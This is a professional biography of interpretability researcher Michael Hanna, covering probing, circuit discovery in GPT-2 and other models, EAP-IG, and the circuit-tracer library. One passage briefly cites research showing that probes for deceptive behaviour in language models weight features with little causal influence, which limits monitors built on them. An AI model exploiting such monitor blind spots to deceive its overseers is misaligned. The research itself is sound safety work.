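# Michael Hanna: a professional biography of the interpretability researcher

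## Education, early research and the start of the doctorate, to 2022

Michael Hanna is a computational linguist at the University of Amsterdam who works on mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a language model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Hanna's best-known work includes a 2023 study of how the language model GPT-2 handles "greater than", and circuit-tracer, an open-source library for tracing the computation behind a model's output, which Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released in 2025. Hanna's homepage divides the research into two questions: what abilities language models have, and how they achieve their performance on linguistic tasks. Both questions go back to Hanna's student years.

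### Education

Hanna graduated from the University of Chicago in June 2020 with honours degrees in computer science (BS, specialising in machine learning) and linguistics (BA). Hanna's CV also lists the summer of 2019 as a software engineer at Orbital Insight in Boston, writing code to detect inaccurate location data, and six months in 2020 as a research assistant in the university's linguistics department.

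Hanna then studied for a master's on a scholarship from the Erasmus Mundus programme in Language and Communication Technologies (LCT), whose students attend two universities and receive a degree from each. Hanna spent 2020–21 at Charles University in Prague and 2021–22 at the University of Trento in Italy. Trento awarded a master's in cognitive science in July 2022, and Charles University awarded one in computer science that September, both with a specialisation in computational linguistics.

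### Looking inside a language model

Nearly all of Hanna's research concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector for a verb can include information about its subject. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The intermediate numbers are called activations. GPT-2 predicts the next token from those before it, while BERT, the Google model in Hanna's early papers, fills in a blank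 using the words on both sides.

A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. To test grammar, a researcher can give a model "The keys near the cabinet" and check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A good score shows that the model can do the task on those sentences, but not how it does it. The model might be using a shortcut that fails on other sentences.

In probing, a researcher collects a model's internal activations from many sentences, labels each one, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to recover the label from the activations. The label might be whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural. In the simplest case the probe is linear and computes σ(w·h + b) for an activation vector h. Training sets the weights w and the number b, and the function σ converts w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new sentences,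 the information can be read from their activations.

Ablation tests whether a model needs a particular part of its internal activity. The researcher removes or replaces that part and looks for a change in the output. Ablation is one kind of causal intervention, an experiment that alters a model's internals and observes the effect. With enough such experiments, researchers can try to isolate a circuit, the part of a model's computation that is causally responsible for a given behaviour. Circuits first appear in Hanna's work in 2023. The earlier papers use behavioural tests, probes and interventions.

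### Early papers

Hanna's honours thesis at Chicago, which the computational linguist Allyson Ettinger advised, dealt with variational autoencoders for sentences. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses its input into a short vector and a decoder that rebuilds the input from it. In the variational kind, the encoder maps a sentence x to a probability distribution q(z|x) over vectors z, and training maximises

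E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is larger when the decoder rebuilds the sentence accurately. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from p(z), a fixed, simple distribution. This penalty keeps the space of vectors smooth enough to sample from. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Dai and colleagues (2016) applied the method to whole sentences and reported that the vectors could model properties such as style, topic and high-level syntax. Hanna's thesis was about measuring how interpretable such representations are.

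As a research assistant in 2020, Hanna worked on similar topics, testing whether ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, places the different senses of an ambiguous word in separate clusters, and studying how BERT's ability to fill in blanks relates to its performance on other tasks.

From March to August 2021, Hanna was a research intern at Charles University's Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics in Prague. This led to a paper with David Mareček, *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (2021), about hypernyms, the category words in "is a" relations ("fruit" is a hypernym of "apple"). They gave BERT sentences with a blank where the category word belonged. Ettinger had used the same approach in 2020 and found that BERT gave much the same answers for "A hammer is a ___" and "A hammer is not a ___". Later work on hypernyms had also relied on simple prompts. Hanna and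 Mareček suspected that BERT had learned more than these prompts showed, so they varied the wording, using 863 words from 25 categories.

| Prompt (x is the word given) | First answer correct | Correct when x itself is excluded as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| A(n) x is a type of ___. | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| A(n) x is a ___. | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| My favorite ___ is a(n) x. | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| A handwritten sentence about x, then "A(n) x is a ___." | 42.5% | 44.8% |
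| a ___, such as a(n) x | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| A(n) x is a ___. So is a(n) [second word from the same category]. | 51.7% | 57.4% |

The most explicit prompt, "type of", did worst. For "mauve", it produced "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which may be mauve but are not categories of colour. Adding a second word helped by settling which sense was meant. Putting "purple" beside "orange", for example, shows that "orange" means the colour and not the fruit. The scoring was too strict, since it accepted only one category per word and marked "felony" as a wrong answer for "embezzlement". After rechecking a sample of the supposed errors by hand, Hanna and Mareček raised their estimate of the true accuracy to 66.4% for the "such as" prompt and 76% for the "favorite" prompt.

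Hanna and Mareček still declined to conclude that BERT had fully understood the relation, because of the kind of wrong answers it gave. On a harder set of 1,500 words, many of them abstract or technical, BERT's first answer to the "favorite" prompt was "word" 305 times. With the "such as" prompt, "few" was among its top fifteen answers for 438 of the words, presumably because "a few, such as" is ordinary English. Some of BERT's correct answers could also have come from completing familiar phrases. But "my favorite crime is" is very unlikely to be common in the training text, so Hanna and Mareček thought it reasonable to credit some of the success to real learning. Prompting alone could not settle the question. Two years later, Liu, Cohn and Frermann, in *Seeking Clozure*, still called it unclear whether such methods fail because BERT lacks the knowledge or because the methods are bad at extracting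 it.

Hanna and Mareček preferred prompts to probes because a probe is a separately trained model and can learn a task that the original model never learned. In the background section of their 2021 paper, they also remarked that a model can hold information in its activations without relying on it to make predictions. This became the subject of Hanna's master's thesis a year later.

Two of Hanna's other student papers are less closely related to this work. In 2021, he and Ondřej Bojar analysed BERTScore, which measures translation quality by comparing BERT's vectors for a translation with those for a reference text. A 2022 paper, written with co-authors including Raffaella Bernardi of Trento, introduced ACT-Thor, a benchmark for understanding actions in simulated environments.

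### The master's thesis

Mareček and Roberto Zamparelli of Trento supervised the thesis, which Hanna defended in Prague on 2 September 2022. In *Investigating Large Language Models' Representations Of Plurality Through Probing Interventions* (2022), Hanna argued that probing and behavioural studies are "too weak to allow us to draw conclusions" about how language models process language. The test case was subject–verb agreement. In "The keys near the cabinet are old", the verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". To choose the right verb, a model needs information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

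The thesis used two methods. Probes first showed that the number of the subject can be read from the model's activations throughout the sentence. In the example, a probe would be able to tell from the activations at a word like "near" that the subject is plural. Causal interventions then tested which of this information affects the model's behavior. The results suggested that the model uses only the information in linguistically relevant tokens, most obviously the subject.

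Hanna also combined the two methods in what the thesis calls probing interventions. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and a researcher can edit an activation along that direction, for instance to change "plural" to "singular". If the probe has found the encoding the model uses, the predicted verb should change too. Only some probes passed this test, so a probe can be accurate and still misrepresent how the model stores a property.

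The architecture makes it easy for a model to carry information it does not use. Suppose an attention head in an early layer copies the grammatical number of "keys" to several other positions. A probe at any of those positions will detect it, but the form of the verb depends on what later heads bring to the verb's position. If those heads take the number from "keys" alone, erasing it at "near" does not change the verb. Probe results can also be misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech, and that a sufficiently expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise.

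Other researchers were also moving from correlational to causal analysis. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes this shift in work from 2021 onwards, including "amnesic probing", in which Elazar and colleagues erased a property from a model's activations and checked whether the model's predictions changed. In the thesis, Hanna examined whether information was used at each token, which made it possible to distinguish places where the same information is used from places where it is not.

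Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček published the work as *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information: A Case Study* at EACL 2023, the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The thesis also won one of the two 2023 Alvise Comel prizes for master's theses at Trento's Center for Mind and Brain Sciences that connect AI with cognitive neuroscience.

Later studies support the positive half of the result. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports strong evidence that BERT encodes the subject's number linearly and uses it to conjugate verbs. The same paper points to a difficulty with the negative half. When an edit fails to change the verb, the model may not be using the information, or the edit may have missed the form in which the model stores it, so the paper's method can never show that BERT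 does not use a linear encoding. The same problem applies to any claim that a model doesn't use some information, including the thesis's claim, though replacing a token's whole activation is less likely to miss the information than editing one direction in it.

Later studies looked well beyond grammar and found that probes can both detect information a model doesn't use and miss information it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image showing the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined probes for truthful and deceptive behaviour in language models, where the practical stakes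 are higher because a monitor built on such a probe is limited by what the probe detects. Many of the internal features that the probes weighted were readouts with little influence on behaviour. A smaller set consistently affected both the probe and the model.

### The ELLIS doctorate

Hanna's doctorate began on 1 September 2022, the day before the thesis defence in Prague. It is based at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) and runs through ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of AI researchers. According to its *PhD & Postdoc Program Details*, ELLIS offers doctoral students joint supervision, events and contacts. It does not employ or fund them. Hanna is on the academic track, in which the two supervisors work in different countries and the student spends at least six months at the second institution.

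Hanna's supervisor in Amsterdam is Sandro Pezzelle, an assistant professor at the ILLC who completed a doctorate at Trento under Bernardi. Pezzelle studies meaning in language models, models that combine language and vision, and how human speakers acquire and use word meanings. Hanna's second supervisor, Yonatan Belinkov, is at the Technion in Haifa and works on the interpretability and robustness of language models. According to the Technion profile, Belinkov's doctoral thesis at MIT analysed the internal representations of language in deep learning models. Belinkov had also worked on the problem of Hanna's thesis. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) examined whether a probe's accuracy implies that the information is relevant to the model's task.

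The plan for the doctorate combines the two supervisors' fields. ELLIS lists the project as "Interpreting NLP models through the lens of cognition and linguistics" (NLP is natural language processing) and describes its aim as finding out whether transformers acquire the same linguistic knowledge as people and process language in the same way, or whether their performance comes from something unrelated to human processing. Hanna was to use techniques and knowledge from cognitive science and linguistics to study both the models' behaviour and their internal mechanisms. The hope was to make models more robust and better at generalising, and to learn something about how humans acquire and process language.

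ELLIS also lists a planned exchange from 1 September 2023 to 1 March 2024 and gives 31 August 2026 as the end of the doctorate. Hanna's CV later gave an expected completion date of around October 2026, which the 2025 version moved to around March 2027.

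## Doctoral research on component circuits, 2023 to 2025

Four months into the doctorate, Hanna moved from probing to circuits. Hanna's CV lists a research residency in January and February 2023 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley whose REMIX programme taught mechanistic interpretability techniques. The project from the residency became a NeurIPS paper, and circuits remained the main subject of the doctorate until 2025. These were component circuits, made up of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, called edges.

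### Greater-than in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Hanna and Liu ran the first experiments, Variengien supervised, and Hanna ran the final experiments and drafted the paper.

A typical prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 completes sensibly. The prompts used 120 nouns for things that last, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". They left out years like 1700, which GPT-2 reads as one token and so never sees split into "17" and "00". If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and p(y) for the probability of the end year y, the score is the probability difference:

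Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. The probabilities rose sharply just after YY and fell 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because the model had learned how long wars and dynasties tend to last.

To find the circuit, the team used path patching. They gave a component a second version of each prompt, with a start year ending in "01", and let the change reach the output along only one chosen path. A component that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, and the score drops if that path matters. Working backwards from the output, they found that the largest direct contributions came from the last four MLPs (numbered 8 to 11) and one attention head in layer 9. An MLP has no access to earlier positions in the sentence, so other components had to supply the start year. By patching the paths into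 the MLPs, the team found six more heads, in layers 5 to 8.

They then tested the whole circuit by giving the "01" prompts to everything outside it. The score was 0.727, which they put at 89.5% of the full model's performance. When they gave the "01" prompts only to the circuit, the score fell to −0.366.

To find out what each component does, they multiplied its output by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final vectors into scores for tokens. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which tokens the component promotes. The heads attend to the start year and promote that same number, so they appear to copy it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years above the start year, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the next fifty. MLP 8 works mostly through the later MLPs. No single neuron in MLP 10 computes greater-than, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of promoted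 years and the right pattern changes with the start year. Adding the outputs of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of greater-than.

It remained unclear how the MLPs make the comparison. The vectors reaching them are ordered by start year, but removing the dimensions that hold this order barely changed the score, even though the order was seemingly something a model could calculate with. As in Hanna's master's thesis, information that a researcher can read from the activations mattered less than it seemed to.

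The circuit also works beyond the original sentence. With everything outside it ablated, GPT-2 kept 98.8% of its performance on prompts saying that something started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it kept only 67.8%, but adding one more MLP and two heads to the circuit raised this to 90.3%. GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it should not. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and leaves the start year to be filled in, the model still predicts a later year, through the same components. For "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could solve, the model relies on other components and repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The MLPs could be a lookup table of memorised years that certain contexts trigger.

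The evidence covers one small model and a narrow family of prompts, but it was detailed enough to make the greater-than task a useful reference case. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* later used the task to test a newer tracing method because its circuit was well understood and relied heavily on MLPs.

### Animacy

Hanna's other main paper of 2023, *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023), was a behavioural study that tested whether models trained only on text treat living and non-living things as people do. English mostly shows the difference indirectly, through the verbs and adjectives that suit each kind. The team tested ten models, from GPT-2 small to the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, and repeated experiments in which people heard or read stories about, for example, a talking oar. The original experimenters had measured the N400,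 a brain response that is stronger for words that don't fit their context. For the models, the team used surprisal, −log₂ p(word | context), which is high when a word is unexpected.

In 60 stories, models' surprisal was high at the first mention of an object acting like a person and much lower by the third. By then, people found an oar acting like a person no stranger than a sailor. Only the largest models matched this, and in the rest the difference between object and person remained significant. Repetition alone could explain the drop, so a second experiment measured surprisal at an adjective near the end of the story. After a story about a diamond that likes singing songs and eating erasers, surprisal was lower for "foolish" than for "valuable". Without the story, the order reversed. The models were therefore using the context, though surprisal does not show how.

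### Edge attribution patching and faithfulness

Finding the greater-than circuit took many separate interventions, and larger models require more. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and testing them exactly requires running the model again for each one. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) worked on a faster method and on how to tell whether the circuits it finds are correct.

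The method starts from pairs of prompts. A clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", and its corrupted partner "The key on the cabinet". A metric M measures how strongly the model favours the answer to the clean prompt, here "are" over "is", and the loss L is −M. In activation patching, a researcher replaces the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted run and records the change in L. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates this change for all edges at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

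(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL(s),

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL(s) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt s. The gradient says how fast the loss changes if that input changes slightly. EAP needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients.

The weakness is that the gradient describes the loss only near the clean prompt. If the loss is flat there, EAP scores the edge at zero even when a full replacement would do a lot of damage. The repair, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

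(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m.

Here e and e′ are the vectors that represent the clean and corrupted prompts at the model's input. Averaging along this path comes from earlier work on identifying which input words matter to a prediction. Five steps were enough in practice.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an edge's value x is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is 2 − x when x is below 2 and 0 otherwise. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. The gradient at x = 4 is 0, so EAP scores the edge (0 − 4) × 0 = 0. If x changes evenly as the prompts blend, EAP-IG averages the gradients at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is −0.4 and the score is (0 − 4) × (−0.4) = 1.6.

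After scoring the edges, a researcher keeps the most important ones and checks the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. In this work, ablating an edge means giving it its value from the corrupted run. Faithfulness is

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m_C is the score with only the circuit intact, m is the full model's score on clean prompts and m_∅ its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model. The aim was a circuit with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

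On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits when both methods used the task's own metric. The gain in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small greater-than circuits and at least 0.2 for naming the country a capital belongs to. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges, because EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, without which little else works. EAP-IG did worse than exact activation patching on indirect object identification, in which the model reads that Mary and John went out and that John gave something to someone, and must answer "Mary". Circuits from exact activation patching soon passed 0.8 faithfulness, while EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off around 0.6.

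Researchers had often judged such methods by overlap, the share of components that an automatically found circuit has in common with one found by hand. EAP did well by that standard. But overlap counts every component equally, so a circuit with nearly all the right components can score well and still fail because it lacks one essential edge.

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare circuits for two tasks. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated across task pairs (0.86 when counting components), mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common cannot do each other's tasks and nearly identical ones can. At intermediate levels, overlap is a poor predictor of faithfulness. The circuit for hypernyms ("diamonds" are "gems") and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had an overlap of 0.58. The hypernym circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task,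 but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernyms. No symmetric measure, such as overlap, can capture this difference. Faithfulness can also mislead, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the right answer, even though they are part of how the model behaves. Hanna and colleagues therefore selected edges by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful, but could not prove that the circuits were complete.

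In 2024 Hanna received an OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, which paid a stipend and research costs for work on mechanistic interpretability. That year Hanna also co-taught an EACL tutorial on interpretability methods for transformers. Hanna designed and taught a week-long master's workshop on mechanistic interpretability in Amsterdam.

### Circuits across training, size and type of task

A faster method let Hanna compare many circuits. He first did so in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper led by Curt Tigges, with Qinan Yu and Stella Biderman. In *Fellowship Proposal*, Hanna describes it as a study of how mechanisms emerge and change over training. The main result, given in the title, matters for work like the greater-than paper because researchers do most detailed circuit analysis on small, fully trained models.

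In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle took up the question behind Hanna's doctorate, whether models process language as people do. Neuroscientists have described a language network in the human brain that responds to words and grammar but not to mathematics or reasoning. In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew a matching distinction between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). They suggested that models might improve by separating the two as the brain does. Hanna and his coauthors tested whether training had already produced such a separation.

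The five models had 2 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Five tasks were formal, such as subject–verb agreement, hypernyms and the plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults"). Five were functional, including greater-than, naming capitals and tracking which object is in which box. For each task and model, the team ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then compared circuits by overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, and by cross-task faithfulness, how well one task's circuit performs another task.

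| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The team found no distinct language network when they measured how much the circuits overlapped. Circuits for formal tasks shared little with those for functional tasks, but they shared hardly more with each other. Much of what all the circuits shared was a "backbone" of MLPs running through every layer. A division did appear in cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. The formal tasks formed their own cluster on this measure, and the division became clearer when the team built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

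Hanna and colleagues gave some weight to the second measure because it counts important edges more heavily, whereas overlap treats all edges alike. The figures are still low. A faithfulness of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, so the cluster shows relative similarity, not a single shared mechanism. The study also covered few tasks and used a single faithfulness threshold for all circuits.

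In a follow-up by other researchers, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) looked more closely at one functional ability, arithmetic. They used EAP-IG on five models and varied the wording of arithmetic problems. "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" led to similar circuits, but asking the model to spell out the first expression instead of solving it led to a different one. So the circuit depended more on the operation than on the symbols. They also compared two tasks that both require working out structure, one on short sentences and one on sums, and neither circuit could do the other's task. Arithmetic and linguistic circuits were largely separate at three circuit sizes.

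Kisako and colleagues found a clearer separation than Hanna's study did, but they tested a narrower contrast. Arithmetic is only one functional ability, and they used three of the same formal tasks as Hanna's study. Both studies also depend on EAP-IG, so the pattern may come partly from the method.

### Testing the method

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), whose 23 authors include Hanna and Belinkov, gave the field its first standard way to compare circuit-finding methods. Its circuit track was based on a library Hanna had built for finding circuits in modern open models.

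In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit can pass the usual tests and still reveal little about its task. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. With EAP-IG, components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up a median 88.6% of each example's circuit, so component circuits were consistent across examples. But they were not specific to their task, since ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but less consistent, with only 3.9% of each example's circuit recurring.

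The likely reason is the MLP backbone. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs. The result is compatible with the low cross-task faithfulness in Hanna's study, because removing an MLP that every task needs will damage every task, but keeping it does not make one task's circuit sufficient for another. The comparison with a second attribution method, RelP, is more troubling. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Whether a component appears in a circuit may therefore depend heavily on the attribution method.

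Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, questioned the assumption that a task has one mechanism. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and extracted a single circuit from a Llama model. It reached a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, even though it combined two mechanisms. Circuits extracted for each task separately scored close to zero or below on the other task's prompts.

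The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. In a Qwen model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their edge scores before extracting circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses to test. The greater-than paper had already reported a smaller version of this problem, in which the circuit needed an extra MLP and two more heads to handle lists of years.

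In 2025, Hanna saw another limit of component circuits, which identify the parts of a model that perform a task but do not explain what each part represents. In the greater-than study, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had to work that out by hand for every head and MLP. Hanna planned to spend the rest of the doctorate on feature circuits, whose parts ideally each represent a single concept.

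## The Anthropic Fellowship and the circuit-tracer library, 2025

The parts of a component circuit are hard to label because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Researchers had found one in BERT that was active on sentences about the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. The likely cause is superposition, in which a model stores concepts as overlapping directions in activation space because it has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Emmanuel Ameisen, an Anthropic researcher who mentored Hanna in 2025, gave a small example in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview. Two neurons span a plane, and a model could fit five concepts into that plane by arranging them like the spokes of a wheel, in which case neither neuron would stand for any one concept.

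### Features and ambiguous sentences

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary model that tries to separate these directions. It expands an activation vector x into a much longer vector f, then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to bring x̂ close to x, while a penalty keeps most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a feature. Because a feature is inactive on almost all text, a researcher can often work out what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature circuit links features into a graph that runs from the model's input to its output.

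Hanna's first study of feature circuits was with Aaron Mueller of Northeastern University and the Technion. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) examined garden path sentences, which suggest one structure at first and then turn out to have another. For example, "The guitarist knew the song" can end there or continue with "was too long". People slow down when such a sentence continues in the less expected way, and psycholinguists have long argued about whether readers keep one structure in mind or several. Hanna and Mueller studied the same question in language models. They presented the paper at NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference.

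Hanna and Mueller began with 72 sentences of three types and wrote unambiguous versions of each, for example by replacing "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, or "arrived", which cannot take one. They dropped one type because the model gave little probability to any of the continuations they measured. For the other two, they estimated how much each feature shifted the balance between the two continuations by averaging gradients, much as EAP-IG does. In the small model Pythia-70M, they found 65 features for sentences like "signed the bill" and 155 for sentences like "knew the song", and labelled all of them by hand.

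Most features in the early layers detected single words. One responded only to "the", and it affected which reading the model preferred even though "the" is neutral between them. Later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. To test these labels, Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause features back to "signed". This reversed the model's preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The model represented both readings of the ambiguous sentences, with features for each active at once.

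The circuits were far from complete. Their faithfulness, ideally 1, was 3.48 for the "signed" sentences and 0.20 for the "knew" sentences, and getting close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features. The interventions are good evidence for what the labelled features do, but the study doesn't explain the whole mechanism.

Hanna and Mueller also tested what happens after the ambiguity is resolved. They gave Gemma 2 (2B), a larger model, sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" It answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for one sentence type and 70.9% for the other. If it had gone back to its earlier analysis, the circuit for the answer should have reused the subject and object features. The two sets of features hardly overlapped (0% and 0.2%), and adjusting the grammatical features barely changed the accuracy. The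 features that mattered most were unrelated to either reading. Many promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that activate on phrases like "Of course".

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, launched its Fellows Program in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The program funds people outside the company to do AI safety research, with Anthropic staff as mentors. Anthropic planned a pilot of 10 to 15 Fellows who would work full time for six months without becoming employees. Each was meant to produce a research paper as first or joint first author. Hanna was a Fellow in Berkeley from March to September 2025, working with Mateusz Piotrowski under Ameisen and Jack Lindsey.

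The mentors' team published its method for tracing feature circuits in March 2025, the month the fellowship began. *Circuit Tracing*, with Ameisen as lead author, described the method and tried it on an 18-layer language model. A companion paper led by Lindsey applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside researchers had no public code for the method and could not run it on Claude's internals. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote an open implementation for models with public weights, and Anthropic announced it on 29 May in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). A later Anthropic recruitment page loosely credits Fellows with introducing the method itself.

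Decode Research integrated the library into Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. Curt Tigges, Decode Research's science lead, had led the 2024 paper on circuits across training and scale.

### How circuit-tracer works

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library as covering three steps for which researchers had needed several tools: finding a circuit, displaying and labelling it, and testing it. The library uses auxiliary models that have already been trained, since many libraries for training them already existed.

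Those auxiliary models are transcoders. An SAE rebuilds the activations at one place in the model, which leaves the MLPs between one set of features and the next unexplained. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's own computation:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the input to the MLP, h̃′ is the predicted output, and z is the list of features, often 32 times as long as h. The function f, such as ReLU, never outputs negative values. The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder.

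A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts the output of one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the input at one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones, and the library adds up the contributions at each layer. CLTs give sparser circuits, but they take a lot of compute to train because each feature needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to. In a joint review by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen, Hanna and colleagues reported that CLTs generally did better than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

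Given a prompt, circuit-tracer runs the model and records which features are active. It then needs the direct effect of each feature on each later one, meaning the effect that does not pass through other features. In an ordinary transformer, this is hard to calculate because attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) and normalisation (which rescales vectors between layers) both change with the input. The method freezes them at the values they had on this prompt. The input to any feature is then a weighted sum of everything earlier, and the direct effect of a source s on a target t is simply

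A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection through the frozen layers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two features feed into a feature that promotes "Austin". A "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4, and a "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5. Ignoring constants, the "Austin" feature receives 2 from the first and 1.5 from the second, and the total of 3.5 determines its activation.

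The gradient gives the exact answer here, unlike in EAP and EAP-IG, because the function is linear. This holds only for the frozen model, since in the real model, removing "Texas" could also change where the attention heads attend.

One backward pass from a target node gives the direct effect of every earlier node on it. The library repeats this for up to ten of the most likely next tokens and for the features to build the attribution graph. Longer prompts have more active features, so users can limit how many the library traces back from.

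Because attention is frozen, a graph can't show why an attention head attended to "Dallas", though it can show information moving from "Dallas" to the end of a sentence. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed an extension that accounts for attention. Neuronpedia has since added a tracer, based on work by the group OpenMOSS, that shows which pairs of features lead one position to attend to another.

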